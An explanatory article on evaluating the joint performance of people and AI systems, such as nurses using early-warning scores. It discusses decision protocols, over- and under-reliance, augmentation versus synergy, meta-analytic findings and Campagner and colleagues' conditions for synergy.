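# Testing how well people and AI systems decide together before deployment

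## Why a person and an AI system have to be tested together

Joint performance is the quality of the final decisions when a person and an AI system both contribute to them, as when a radiologist reads a scan with the help of a detection program or an engineer can stop an automated plan. Developers usually test the AI system alone, and professions examine their members without one. Joint testing gives the person and the system the same cases and scores their final decisions. Ideally, it happens before deployment, while the system's designers can still change it.

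On hospital wards, for example, nurses routinely convert a patient's vital signs into an early-warning score, which estimates the risk of sudden deterioration. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* sets out the points for NEWS2, the version that NHS England endorses. A breathing rate of 12 to 20 a minute scores zero, 21 to 24 scores two, and 25 or more scores three. Systolic blood pressure between 91 and 100 scores two, and so does being on oxygen. A patient who breathes 22 times a minute, has a systolic pressure of 98 and is on oxygen therefore scores at least six, above the usual threshold of five for calling help.

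If the same patient were not on oxygen, the score would be four. The nurse's own judgement would then matter, because staff should also call for help when they are worried despite a low score. *Exploring Ward Registered Nurses' Emotional Responses When Caring for Clinically Deteriorating Patients* describes this rule. NEWS2 is simple addition, not AI, but a nurse using a machine-learning system for the same purpose faces the same choice about whether to call for help.

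### Three things to test

A hospital could test an early-warning score alone, the triage nurse alone, or the decisions nurses make using the score. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) tested the scores and the nurses separately, on 361,927 visits to an emergency department in Rome. It compared the urgency category the nurse chose on arrival with five early-warning scores, computed from the same patients' vital signs, as predictors of death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient who had one of these outcomes was ranked as higher risk than a random patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.872 for the nurses' categories and 0.875 for the best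 score, a difference well within chance.

Despite the near tie, the nurses and the scores had different strengths. Nurses beat every score at predicting intensive-care admission, while four of the five scores beat the nurses at predicting death. Bonadia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the nurses' advantage may be circular, since a triage category can influence who gets an intensive-care bed. A nurse who used a score well might do better than either alone, but the study did not measure decisions that nurses made with a score available.

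A year-long trial of CONCERN, a machine-learning early-warning system, covered 60,893 hospital encounters across 74 units, about half of them with the system. It found a 35.6% lower risk of death where staff had the tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*. That result reflects the combined effect of the software, the nurses and whoever responded to their calls. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN's model draws on how often and when nurses check their patients, so the system can hardly be scored on its own. If nurses changed their habits in response to it, its inputs would change too.

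The separate scores of a person and an AI system don't determine how well they will decide together. In an invented example, a nurse and an AI system each judge whether 100 patients need urgent help. Alone, the nurse is right about 80 patients and the AI system about 85. They are both right about 70 and both wrong about 5. They disagree on the other 25, where the nurse is right about 10 and the AI system about 15. With these same separate scores, the final decisions could be right for 95 patients if the nurse always picks the right side of a disagreement, or for only 70 if she always picks the wrong side.

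It gets worse, because the two scores do not fix the overlap either. If the AI is right about every patient the nurse gets right, they disagree on only 5 patients and the joint result must lie between 80 and 85. If they never err on the same patient, they disagree on 35 and the result can lie anywhere from 65 to 100. (All of this assumes that the nurse leaves a shared answer alone.)

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the general version. For each case, it records whether the person's unaided judgement, the AI output and the final decision were each right, which gives eight possible combinations. The shares of cases in each combination must add up to one, so seven of them can vary freely. Fixing the person's accuracy and the AI's accuracy leaves five degrees of freedom, which can't be determined without data on the final decisions.

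### Decision protocols

When the person and the AI disagree, the outcome depends partly on the decision protocol, meaning the order in which they give their judgements and the rule for who makes the final decision.

In the simplest protocol, the person sees the AI's advice along with the case and then decides. This is quick, but a nurse working this way never forms a judgement without the advice, so nobody can tell afterwards whether she would have judged the patient correctly on her own. If she commits to an answer before seeing the advice and may then revise it, her unaided answer is on record, but she has to do the full work on every case.

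When the AI is the second reader, the person finishes the case first, and the system's output matters only where it differs from the person's judgment. A disagreement might trigger another look, a colleague's opinion or an automatic alarm. The ward rule for early-warning scores is similar, since either a high score or a worried nurse is enough to bring help. Campagner and colleagues call such a rule "diagnostic alertness" and the opposite rule, under which both must agree before anyone acts, "diagnostic skepticism". Alertness misses fewer sick patients than skepticism but produces more false alarms.

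Designers can also divide the cases between the person and the system. In research on "learning to defer", developers train a system to decide some cases itself and pass the others to a human expert. The joint result then depends on whether the system sends the expert the cases that the expert handles better. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) distinguishes this approach from methods that merge a human and an AI prediction on the same case, and points out that most of the merging methods don't account for the expert's time. That is a serious omission for a hospital, where experts' time is often scarce.

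Finally, the AI can act while a person reviews. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, draw finer distinctions than most between versions of this arrangement. A human approver must say yes before the AI acts. A human selector picks from several of the AI's plans. Under "command by veto", the AI goes ahead unless the person stops it, so it proceeds whether the person agrees or is just distracted.

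Singh and Szajnfarber tested these arrangements in a simulated minefield. A drone scans the road ahead, a human or an AI classifies it as clear or not clear, and a ground vehicle takes the chosen route. The simulated AI was faster, but its accuracy varied a lot between terrains. The simulated human was slower and more consistent. Changing the human's role while holding technical performance constant changed both travel time and the number of mines hit. The results of mixed arrangements did not always fall between the human-only and AI-only results. Using a larger map with the same density of mines also changed how some arrangements performed relative to others.

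The human operators in this simulation were rules in a program, though. In one arrangement, the simulated operator's threshold for stepping in changed with each correct AI decision and rose by 20% after a mine strike. The simulation is good evidence that the protocol can matter a great deal, but it provides only weak evidence about which protocol suits real operators.

### Reliance is not trust

Reliance is what a person does with AI advice. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. The invented nurse from above can show both. Suppose she decides first, then sees the advice, and settles the 25 disagreements like this:

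| Nurse's first judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Patients | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 70 | agreement |
| right | wrong | right | 6 | she rejects wrong advice |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 | over-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 9 | she accepts right advice |
| wrong | right | wrong | 6 | under-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 5 | shared error |

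Her final decisions are right for 85 patients, five more than she got right alone and the same number the AI got right alone. The total does not show that she rejected six correct pieces of advice and followed four wrong ones. These two faults need opposite remedies, because urging her to follow the system more would probably reduce the first and increase the second.

In the last row, the nurse ends up with the AI's wrong answer, which fits the definition of over-reliance, but the advice did not cause her error. Under a protocol that shows the advice first, those five patients look the same as the four whom the advice harmed. Terms also vary. When a person drops a wrong judgement for right advice, most readers would call that sensible, but Campagner and colleagues call it "beneficial over-reliance".

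On real wards, there are signs that nurses rely on early warning scores both too much and too little. A scoping review of 23 articles, summarised in *Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management*, found evidence that nurses rely heavily on charted scores instead of assessing the patient. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes failure to call for help after abnormal readings as common. Some of these failures may not be under-reliance, because NEWS2 can generate over 35 alerts per 100 patient-days, some patients have a raised score in their normal state, and nurses are expected under national guidance to use their judgement about whom to see first. The usual threshold of five also misses about 15% of episodes, so a nurse who never acts on a lower score is over-relying on it. An observer can count the alerts that nurses ignored,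 but can't tell how many they should have ignored without knowing which alerts were right.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats trust as the level of belief or confidence that people place in AI. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but it is not the same as reliance. *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* reports that 13 of 14 nurses described AI tools as a support for their clinical decisions, and cautions that these are perceptions and not evidence of better decisions. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* reports a larger survey, across several hospitals, about attitudes to AI triage and the intention to use it. Such a survey can help predict whether staff will open the program, but a nurse who distrusts the system may still click "accept" repeatedly during a shift because she has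 no time to question its recommendations.

### From joint cognitive systems to human-AI teams

The idea of treating a person and a machine as one unit dates back at least to 1983, when *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999) was first published. Until then, engineers analysing people and machines at work had dealt mainly with physical and physiological matters, such as reach and fatigue. Hollnagel and Woods argued for studying how the person and machine together perceive, plan and decide, and called the combination a "joint cognitive system".

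Two years later, in *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods applied the idea to the expert systems of the day. He described a hypothetical computer consultant that controls what data the user enters and presents a solution, which the user accepts or overrides. Its designers call it a success if its solutions are "usually" correct. Woods objected that this leaves the user with the hardest job, catching the unusual wrong answer, and gives her little help with it. She is responsible for the outcome, but if the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine would be too serious for her, she has no real authority to override it. She may end up rejecting everything or accepting everything. Woods warned that such a pair might do worse than the machine alone.

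Woods also thought that designers misread the problem when users disliked their systems. They treated the dislike as a defect in the user, to be fixed separately from the machine's accuracy, while Woods saw it as a sign that the user and the machine worked poorly together. He also doubted the safeguard of having the user solve the problem first and then compare answers. This has both parties do the same work, which may help if people are inconsistent or forget things. But he argued that for someone who has settled on one explanation too early, a good aid would widen the search for alternatives, and a second ready-made answer might narrow it.

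Woods, who still works in this area, ran an experiment with Dane Morey and Mike Rayo in which wrong AI predictions badly damaged the judgements of nurses and nursing students at Ohio State University, as the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports. Other researchers now use the term "human-AI teams". Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* describes a 2026 paper by Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues, which proposes a framework for designing teams that spread reasoning, memory and attention across people and AI systems. The framework lists conditions for a team to outperform either party alone, including training and how the task is structured. People still have to test the designs based on it.

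Forty years on, most testing still covers only individual components. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind told a June 2024 workshop, reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), that a review of current practice had found evaluators mostly examining models in isolation. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research gave as one reason that people tend to measure what is easy to measure, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford gave cost as another. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that automated tests, unlike a panel of nurses, are cheap and fast enough to repeat after every small change to a system. Singh and Szajnfarber add that AI laboratories and computer scientists study models while other scholars study effects on society, so neither group focuses on how AI fits into people's work. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent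 work* reviewed reports on AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of the thirteen that met its criteria, two had evaluated a live workflow with nurses in it.

### What early testing saves

The usual argument for testing early is that fixing a fault in a design costs less than fixing one in a working system. Engineers often put numbers on the difference, but those numbers are doubtful. A popular claim is that an error costs 60 to 100 times as much to correct after release as during design. *Rubric*, an online examination of the claim, traces it to course notes from an IBM institute in 1981. The newsletter Computer Things, crediting a search by Laurent Bossavit, concludes that the study usually cited for it does not exist.

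Better sources disagree about how much harder errors are to fix later. Jonette Stecklein of NASA's Johnson Space Center and her colleagues estimated that, in projects such as a military aircraft or a communications satellite, an error in the requirements that costs 1 unit to fix immediately costs 3 to 8 units at the design stage, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. Page found a milder increase for NASA software, where the effort to correct an average error often roughly doubled from one phase to the next. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that late fixes were not consistently or substantially harder than prompt ones.

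None of these sources covers a system that pairs a person with an AI, and there seems to be no sound estimate for one. The case for early testing therefore has to rest on how hard different faults are to fix. If an alert threshold is wrong, a hospital can change a number, much as a programmer patches code. If nurses see the score before they examine the patient, the hospital has to redesign screens, retrain staff, rewrite the policy on who calls whom, and undo habits staff have since formed. That seems closer to rebuilding part of an aircraft, though this is only an analogy. The difference suggests putting the early effort into the decision protocol and leaving the easily adjusted settings for later.

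The popular ratios leave out the cost of testing early. *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a post on the blog of the programmers' association ACCU, argues that finding a mistake early can sometimes cost more than finding it late, and that some mistakes only surface once the parts run together. People who will not read a requirements document may happily try a running program. The same is likely true of nurses on a busy ward, so a test that asks staff to imagine the system from a written description may miss the faults they would notice within minutes of using it.

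## Better than the person, or better than either alone

Before a hospital tests a nurse and an AI system together, it has to choose a baseline. Comparing their joint performance with the nurse's own shows whether the system helps her, but to learn whether combining them was worthwhile, the hospital has to compare it with whichever of them does better alone.

Call the person's score alone H, the AI's score alone A and the pair's score P, where higher is better. Then:

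- Augmentation means P > H, and the gain is P − H.
- Synergy means P > max(H, A), and the gain is P − max(H, A), where max(H, A) is the higher of the two solo scores.

Many papers call synergy "complementarity". Any pair that achieves synergy also achieves augmentation, because max(H, A) is never lower than H. When the person scores higher alone than the AI does, the two gains are equal, so the choice of measure only matters when the AI is better alone. With the AI's help, the nurse in the earlier invented example beat her solo score by 5 patients but only tied the AI's solo score, so the pair achieved augmentation but not synergy.

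Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, originally called these "strong" and "weak" synergy. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer objected to "weak synergy", arguing that a strong AI improves a weak decision-maker's results, but so do Google and Word, and nobody calls that synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues changed the term to "augmentation".

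### One experiment with two verdicts

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people online and gave each of them one of three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone and 25 saw an AI's answers. Another 25 saw the answers plus, for some items, a note on how accurate the AI was with items of that kind. Everyone judged 30 items. Vaccaro and colleagues use two of the tasks to show how differently such pairings can turn out:

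| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The fake-review pairing was the bigger success when judged by augmentation, but a website that only wanted to catch fake reviews would have done better to use the AI alone. A developer would have had to score the AI by itself to find this out.

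Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI's answer. Malone said the same in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. Two tasks with 25 people per condition can't establish this hypothesis.

The synergy figures also depend on which items the researchers picked. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, which was its overall accuracy, but drew 10 of the 30 items from groups on which it did much worse. If it got 18 of the 20 ordinary items right, then a score of 73% means it got only about 4 of the other 10. On an ordinary mix of birds, the AI alone might have scored near 90%, and the pair would have had to beat that instead of 81%. The people's scores could have changed too, so we can't tell whether there would still have been synergy. There are good reasons to test an AI on its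 weak spots, but doing so can lower the score the pair has to beat, so anyone who reports synergy should also report how common those cases are in real use.

### What the experiments add up to

Some experiments measure accuracy, others speed or writing quality, so analysts need a common scale to combine the results. One such scale is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If assisted people average 80 points, unaided people average 75 and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

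Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. On average, the pairs performed better than the people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Those experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and few of them used generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since examined generative AI specifically, using almost entirely different studies. Their run of 26 October 2026 includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI performed better than people without it (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61). For the 171 effect sizes where researchers had also measured the AI alone, the pairs performed worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, interval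 −0.52 to −0.18).

The 0.53 comes from 451 experiments and the −0.35 from only 54, and researchers who score the AI alone may well study different tasks from those who don't, so the two numbers shouldn't be added to conclude that the AI beats people by 0.88. Still, the same pattern has now appeared in two nearly separate bodies of work, on two generations of AI, so a few unusual studies are unlikely to explain it.

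AI agents did most of the work in the new analysis. The authors set the eligibility rules in advance and started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent then followed citations forwards and backwards from each paper that qualified, which produced 15,495 records. A second agent read titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. A third looked for the full texts, decided which papers met the rules, and extracted the means, standard deviations and sample sizes. The process repeats on a schedule, so the published figures will change.

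The researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal reliability study. They also had a model from a different company re-examine 30 papers per stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. That's encouraging, but zero errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Errors at that rate would probably move the averages a little, but they would have to lean heavily in one direction to turn a loss of 0.35 into a gain.

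The variation between experiments is a bigger problem for anyone using these averages. In both comparisons, more than 90% of the spread reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The average is therefore little help in predicting how well a particular nurse will decide with a particular warning system. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed the 8 most unusual of the 54 experiments, the synergy figure shrank to −0.20 but stayed clearly negative, so a designer shouldn't assume synergy without testing for it.

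Comparing the pair with the higher of the two solo scores is also slightly biased against the pair. When the solo scores are close, the higher one may be higher partly by chance, so in a noisy experiment the pair has to beat a score that is a little too high. This can't explain the large losses in experiments where the AI was far ahead of the person, but it could hide a small synergy where the two are well matched.

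The augmentation figure, by contrast, is probably too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over unaided people, a pattern that often appears when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The 2024 analysis showed a similar sign. Neither analysis showed this pattern for synergy.

#### What goes with better results

The 2024 analysis suggested that a pair's performance depended mainly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed the person by g = 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. The type of task also mattered. On decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On creative tasks such as writing, pairs did better (g = 0.19), but this estimate came from only 34 effect sizes and the difference could be due to chance.

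In the 2026 run, relative strength again predicted how much people gained. Pairs beat unaided people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, augmentation and synergy are the same quantity, so the 0.46 from 2024 was also a gain over the unaided person. The newer experiments show no comparably wide margin in that case, so the rule of thumb that a pair works best when the person is stronger may not hold for generative AI.

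Giving the person and the AI different parts of the task was associated with higher augmentation (p = 0.005) and higher synergy (p = 0.031). The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that fixed such a division beforehand, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems in that analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Most of the evidence against synergy therefore concerns this protocol, and a different way of settling disagreements between the person and the AI could change the result.

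Vaccaro and colleagues rightly call the 2026 findings about moderators exploratory. They tested each moderator separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If someone tests twenty features that make no difference, about one will still have p below 0.05 by chance. Experiments that divide the labour may also differ from the rest in their tasks or participants. The result is a good reason to run an experiment in which only the division of labour varies.

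The 2026 run excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it would not cover a hospital's use of a score like NEWS2. It also excludes simulated AI, where experimenters supply the advice themselves.

### How often nobody scores the AI alone

Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 run, about 12%, can show whether a pair achieved synergy. The other 88% compared people with AI to people without it, but not to AI alone.

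Health care does somewhat better, at least in diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of the 87 studies (86 elsewhere in the review) that compared clinicians with and without AI, 76 reported positive results. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, 36 also reported how the AI did alone. Readers of the other 31 cannot tell whether the AI outscored the people it was helping, as in the fake-review case.

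The count of 76 out of 87 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it treats a tiny gain the same as a large one, each study chose its own definition of success, and most measured short-term performance on a task, often in controlled settings. Of the 26 studies on treatment decisions, four measured what happened to patients. Strong and colleagues warn against reading their totals as an estimate of how well collaboration works. They also cite an earlier analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI could improve clinicians' performance but that full synergy was uncommon.

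In medical studies, the AI's own score is useful even if the hospital can never use the AI alone, because it shows how much of the available help the clinicians failed to use. Researchers can defend leaving it out on the grounds that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and that, in many settings, no hospital would let the software decide. But the expensive part of such a study is the clinicians' time, and when the cases already have known answers, running the software on the same cases adds almost nothing to the cost.

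### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object to the 2024 analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They argue that when an experiment gives people half an hour with an unfamiliar AI, we may learn more about first encounters than about working partnerships. They checked whether participants in the analysis's 74 papers ever learned the right answers. The typical study was a single session with no practice, a median of 30 cases and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 gave feedback on outcomes, which means showing participants the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, a person has little chance to discover, for example, that the AI is good at identifying sparrows and bad at identifying gulls.

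Berger and colleagues then compared the effect sizes with and without feedback:

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The support in the first two rows is weak. Berger and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.36, so the data are a little over twice as probable if feedback makes a difference as if it doesn't. The support is much stronger among studies in which the AI explained its answers, with a Bayes factor of 21, while feedback seemed to make no difference in studies without explanations. They interpret this to mean that explanations help people who can check them against the truth and mislead people who can't.

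This is plausible, and it might explain why the 2024 analysis found no overall benefit from explanations, but the evidence is weak. The most favourable figure, 0.30, comes from 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish that such pairs achieve synergy. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback might also have had easier tasks, keener participants or better software. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis with each of the earlier moderators added in turn, and the direction of the effects stayed the same every time. That makes some rival explanations less likely, but it can't account for differences that nobody recorded. They acknowledge that the results are correlational.

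These results may also understate the effect, because most studies reported an average over the whole session, which mixes participants' early mistakes with any skill they gained later. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants came to side with a better-performing AI over time, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

A nurse may not get such feedback. If she calls for help and the patient recovers, she can't tell whether the patient would have recovered anyway. A test that shows her the right answer after every case could overstate how well she will do on the ward, unless the hospital gives her the same practice before she starts. A test without any feedback could make a good design look like a failure. The hospital would have to test both with and without feedback to find out whether it changes the result.

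### A verdict after the fact

Philosophers have raised a different objection, which would stand even if every pair achieved synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that people can establish synergy only afterwards, once they know the right answers. A doctor who disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion can't check whether the two of them are achieving synergy at that moment, because she would have to know the right answer already, and then she would need neither the AI nor the measure.

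The same is true of accuracy, AUC and every other score that depends on known answers, as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge, and those are still in use. Synergy is more fragile because it depends on more things. To measure it, a tester has to record the person's judgement, the AI's output, the protocol and the final decision, and a change in any of them can undo the result. For example, a software update might raise the AI's solo score above the pair's, or the staff might become careless.

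Their other complaints are about what the measure leaves out:

- It is purely relative. If the person is right 40% of the time and the AI 45%, a pair that is right 50% of the time achieves synergy and is still useless.
- An overall gain can hide a loss for one group of patients.
- A yes-or-no verdict treats a gain of a hundredth of a point like a gain of ten points, and takes no account of what the gain cost.
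- It has little theory behind it to explain how two judgements become one better judgement.

Ferrario and colleagues want to keep synergy, but as evidence that the pair is a reliable process. They build on reliabilism, the position in the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. In their version, the process is the person and the AI working under a fixed protocol. A patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis if that process is reliable for that kind of diagnosis.

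A record of past synergy is evidence that a human-AI process is reliable, because it suggests that either party alone would have done worse. This evidence is stronger if the gains were large, lasted through updates and didn't exhaust the staff. Other evidence also matters, including whether the task is well defined, whether anyone has tested the pair under the intended conditions, and whether the institution trains its staff and investigates errors. Synergy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. For example, no pair can outperform an AI that never makes a mistake, but a person who accepts all its answers is still part of a very reliable process.

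This seems right about what a patient needs to know. Its weakness for a tester is that Ferrario and colleagues give no rule for weighing one kind of evidence against another. A hospital whose nurses do worse with an AI than the AI does alone could point to its training courses and audits and still call the process reliable. The synergy test is crude, but its result is much harder to dispute because it comes from a simple subtraction.

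They do offer a formula for the matter of cost. Take the synergy gain, Δ, and subtract the cost of achieving it, c, multiplied by an exchange rate, λ:

net gain = Δ − λc

The exchange rate, λ, is the smallest improvement that the institution will accept per unit of resources used. Suppose a clinic decides that an extra minute of expert time per case is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one error in every 100 cases, so that λ is 0.01 per minute. If the pair prevents one error in 200 cases and takes two extra minutes over each, the net gain is 0.005 − 0.01 × 2, or −0.015, so the clinic shouldn't want the pair even though it has achieved synergy. Choosing λ is hard, and institutions could reasonably choose different values, so a claim that synergy was worth the resources means little without the λ used.

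In health care, c may be larger than it looks. Strong and colleagues describe "hidden work" that collaboration creates, as clinicians check outputs, deal with false alarms and write down their reasons. Throughput measures usually leave this work out.

### When synergy is the wrong target

Synergy is a poor target when an average score hides the errors that matter most. A reviewer of the 2024 paper argued that in bail decisions or radiology, one party usually performs better on average, and people stay involved because they might catch the rare disastrous mistake.

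In an invented example, a nurse alone misjudges 60 of 1,000 patients, including 3 emergencies. The AI alone misjudges 30, including 5 emergencies. Together they misjudge 40, including 1 emergency. The pair's accuracy is 96% and the AI's is 97%, so there is no synergy by this measure. But if a missed emergency counts as 50 times as bad as any other error, the weighted error totals are 207 for the nurse, 275 for the AI and 89 for the pair, so the pair does much better than either alone.

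The authors replied that researchers could weight errors by their severity in the score, and that augmentation also suits high-stakes settings. The first suggestion answers the objection, but the second doesn't really, because augmentation computed from average accuracy is just as insensitive to rare disasters. The remedy is to change what the test measures, whichever comparison the tester uses. But the pair's advantage in the example comes from a handful of emergencies, so a test would need far more than 1,000 patients to show that it wasn't luck.

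In other settings, the AI's solo score has no practical use or, as with CONCERN, hardly exists. The 2024 analysis also had to exclude tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. Where the law or ethics rules out full automation, the hospital's real alternative to the pair is the unaided nurse, so augmentation is the right measure of whether the system is an improvement.

Synergy is sometimes possible but not worth pursuing. Ferrario and colleagues give a hypothetical example, without measurements, of a forensic laboratory where an examiner uses a speaker-recognition tool to help compare recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. Both are very accurate and they usually agree. Working through their disagreements together would improve the results slightly, but each extra round takes up the examiner's time, and she has to document it well enough to defend it under cross-examination.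 The extra work delays hearings and adds to the backlog. The laboratory does better to use the tool only in conditions where others have validated it, and to have colleagues review the work.

For similar reasons, Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement. A developer who has to show that a pair beats both of its members could improve the pair, but could also pick cases on which the AI does badly, as with the bird images, or pair a mediocre system with mediocre staff. The last two would meet the requirement without improving anyone's decisions.

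## How disagreements between person and AI are settled

When a pair falls short of synergy, its total score doesn't show which decisions were responsible. To find out, a hospital can count how often each of Campagner and colleagues' eight "reliance patterns" occurs. Each pattern records whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), in that order. In pattern 011, for example, the person was wrong, but the AI and the final decision were right.

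The table gives their names for the patterns, with counts from two of the seven clinical data sets they analysed. In Endoscopy (HP), doctors watched short videos of the gut and assessed the potential for bleeding. In Endoscopy (Colorectal), they judged whether growths in the bowel were adenomas, which can turn into cancer.

| Pattern | Person | AI | Final decision | Name | HP | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
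| 111 | right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 3,219 | 6,464 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 53 | 173 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 410 | 954 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 75 | 540 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 376 | 827 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 649 | 251 |
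| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 4 | 245 |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 363 | 1,126 |

Other researchers name these patterns differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, lists three names for pattern 010 alone: "under-reliance", "incorrect self-reliance" and "detrimental self-reliance". The digits are therefore safer than the names for comparing studies.

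### The exact condition for synergy

Write N(101) for the number of decisions with pattern 101, and so on. To compare the pair with the AI, subtract the AI's right answers from the pair's. Every pattern in which the AI and the final decision are both right, or both wrong, cancels out. The same works for the person:

- pair minus AI = N(101) + N(001) − N(010) − N(110)
- pair minus person = N(011) + N(001) − N(100) − N(110)

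The pair achieves synergy exactly when both results are above zero. This is the most general of Campagner and colleagues' theorems, slightly rearranged.

It becomes simpler if nobody ever changes an answer that the person and the AI share. Campagner and colleagues call this property Agreement. In symbols, N(001) = N(110) = 0. Two conditions are then left:

- Human Correction means that when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is more likely wrong than right: Pr(AI wrong | final = person ≠ AI) > ½, or N(101) > N(010).
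- Algorithmic Correction means that when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the person is more likely wrong than right: Pr(person wrong | final = AI ≠ person) > ½, or N(011) > N(100).

Given Agreement, a pair achieves synergy if and only if both Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction hold. If the AI does better alone, only Human Correction needs checking, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person. If the person does better alone, only Algorithmic Correction needs checking.

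People sometimes break Agreement, for instance when a doctor drops a right answer that the AI has just confirmed. Campagner and colleagues therefore add a looser condition, Beneficial Aversion, which requires such changes to help at least as often as they hurt (N(001) ≥ N(110)). Together with the two corrections, this condition guarantees synergy, although a pair can also achieve synergy without it.

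The two endoscopy data sets come out as follows:

| Condition | HP | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | fails (4 and 53) | fails (245 and 173) |
| Beneficial Aversion | fails (4 < 53) | holds (245 > 173) |
| Human Correction | fails (410 < 649) | holds (954 > 251) |
| Algorithmic Correction | holds (376 > 75) | holds (827 > 540) |
| Pair minus AI | −288 | +775 |
| Pair minus person | +252 | +359 |

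In HP, people alone were right 73% of the time, the AI alone 83% and the pair 78%, so the pair did better than people alone (augmentation) but not better than the AI (no synergy). In Colorectal, people alone were right 77% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 80%, so the pair did better than either alone (synergy).

The colorectal result is less certain than it looks, though. It comes from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), which reports an experiment with 21 endoscopists and 504 videos. The AI's display changed as the video ran, and in about one reading in seven the endoscopist found its advice uncertain or didn't notice it. The AI's score of 73% counts all of those readings as AI errors, and excluding them raises it to 85%. When a program interpreted the display instead of the endoscopists,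 with uncertain output still counted as wrong, the AI scored 79.3%, less than one point below the pair.

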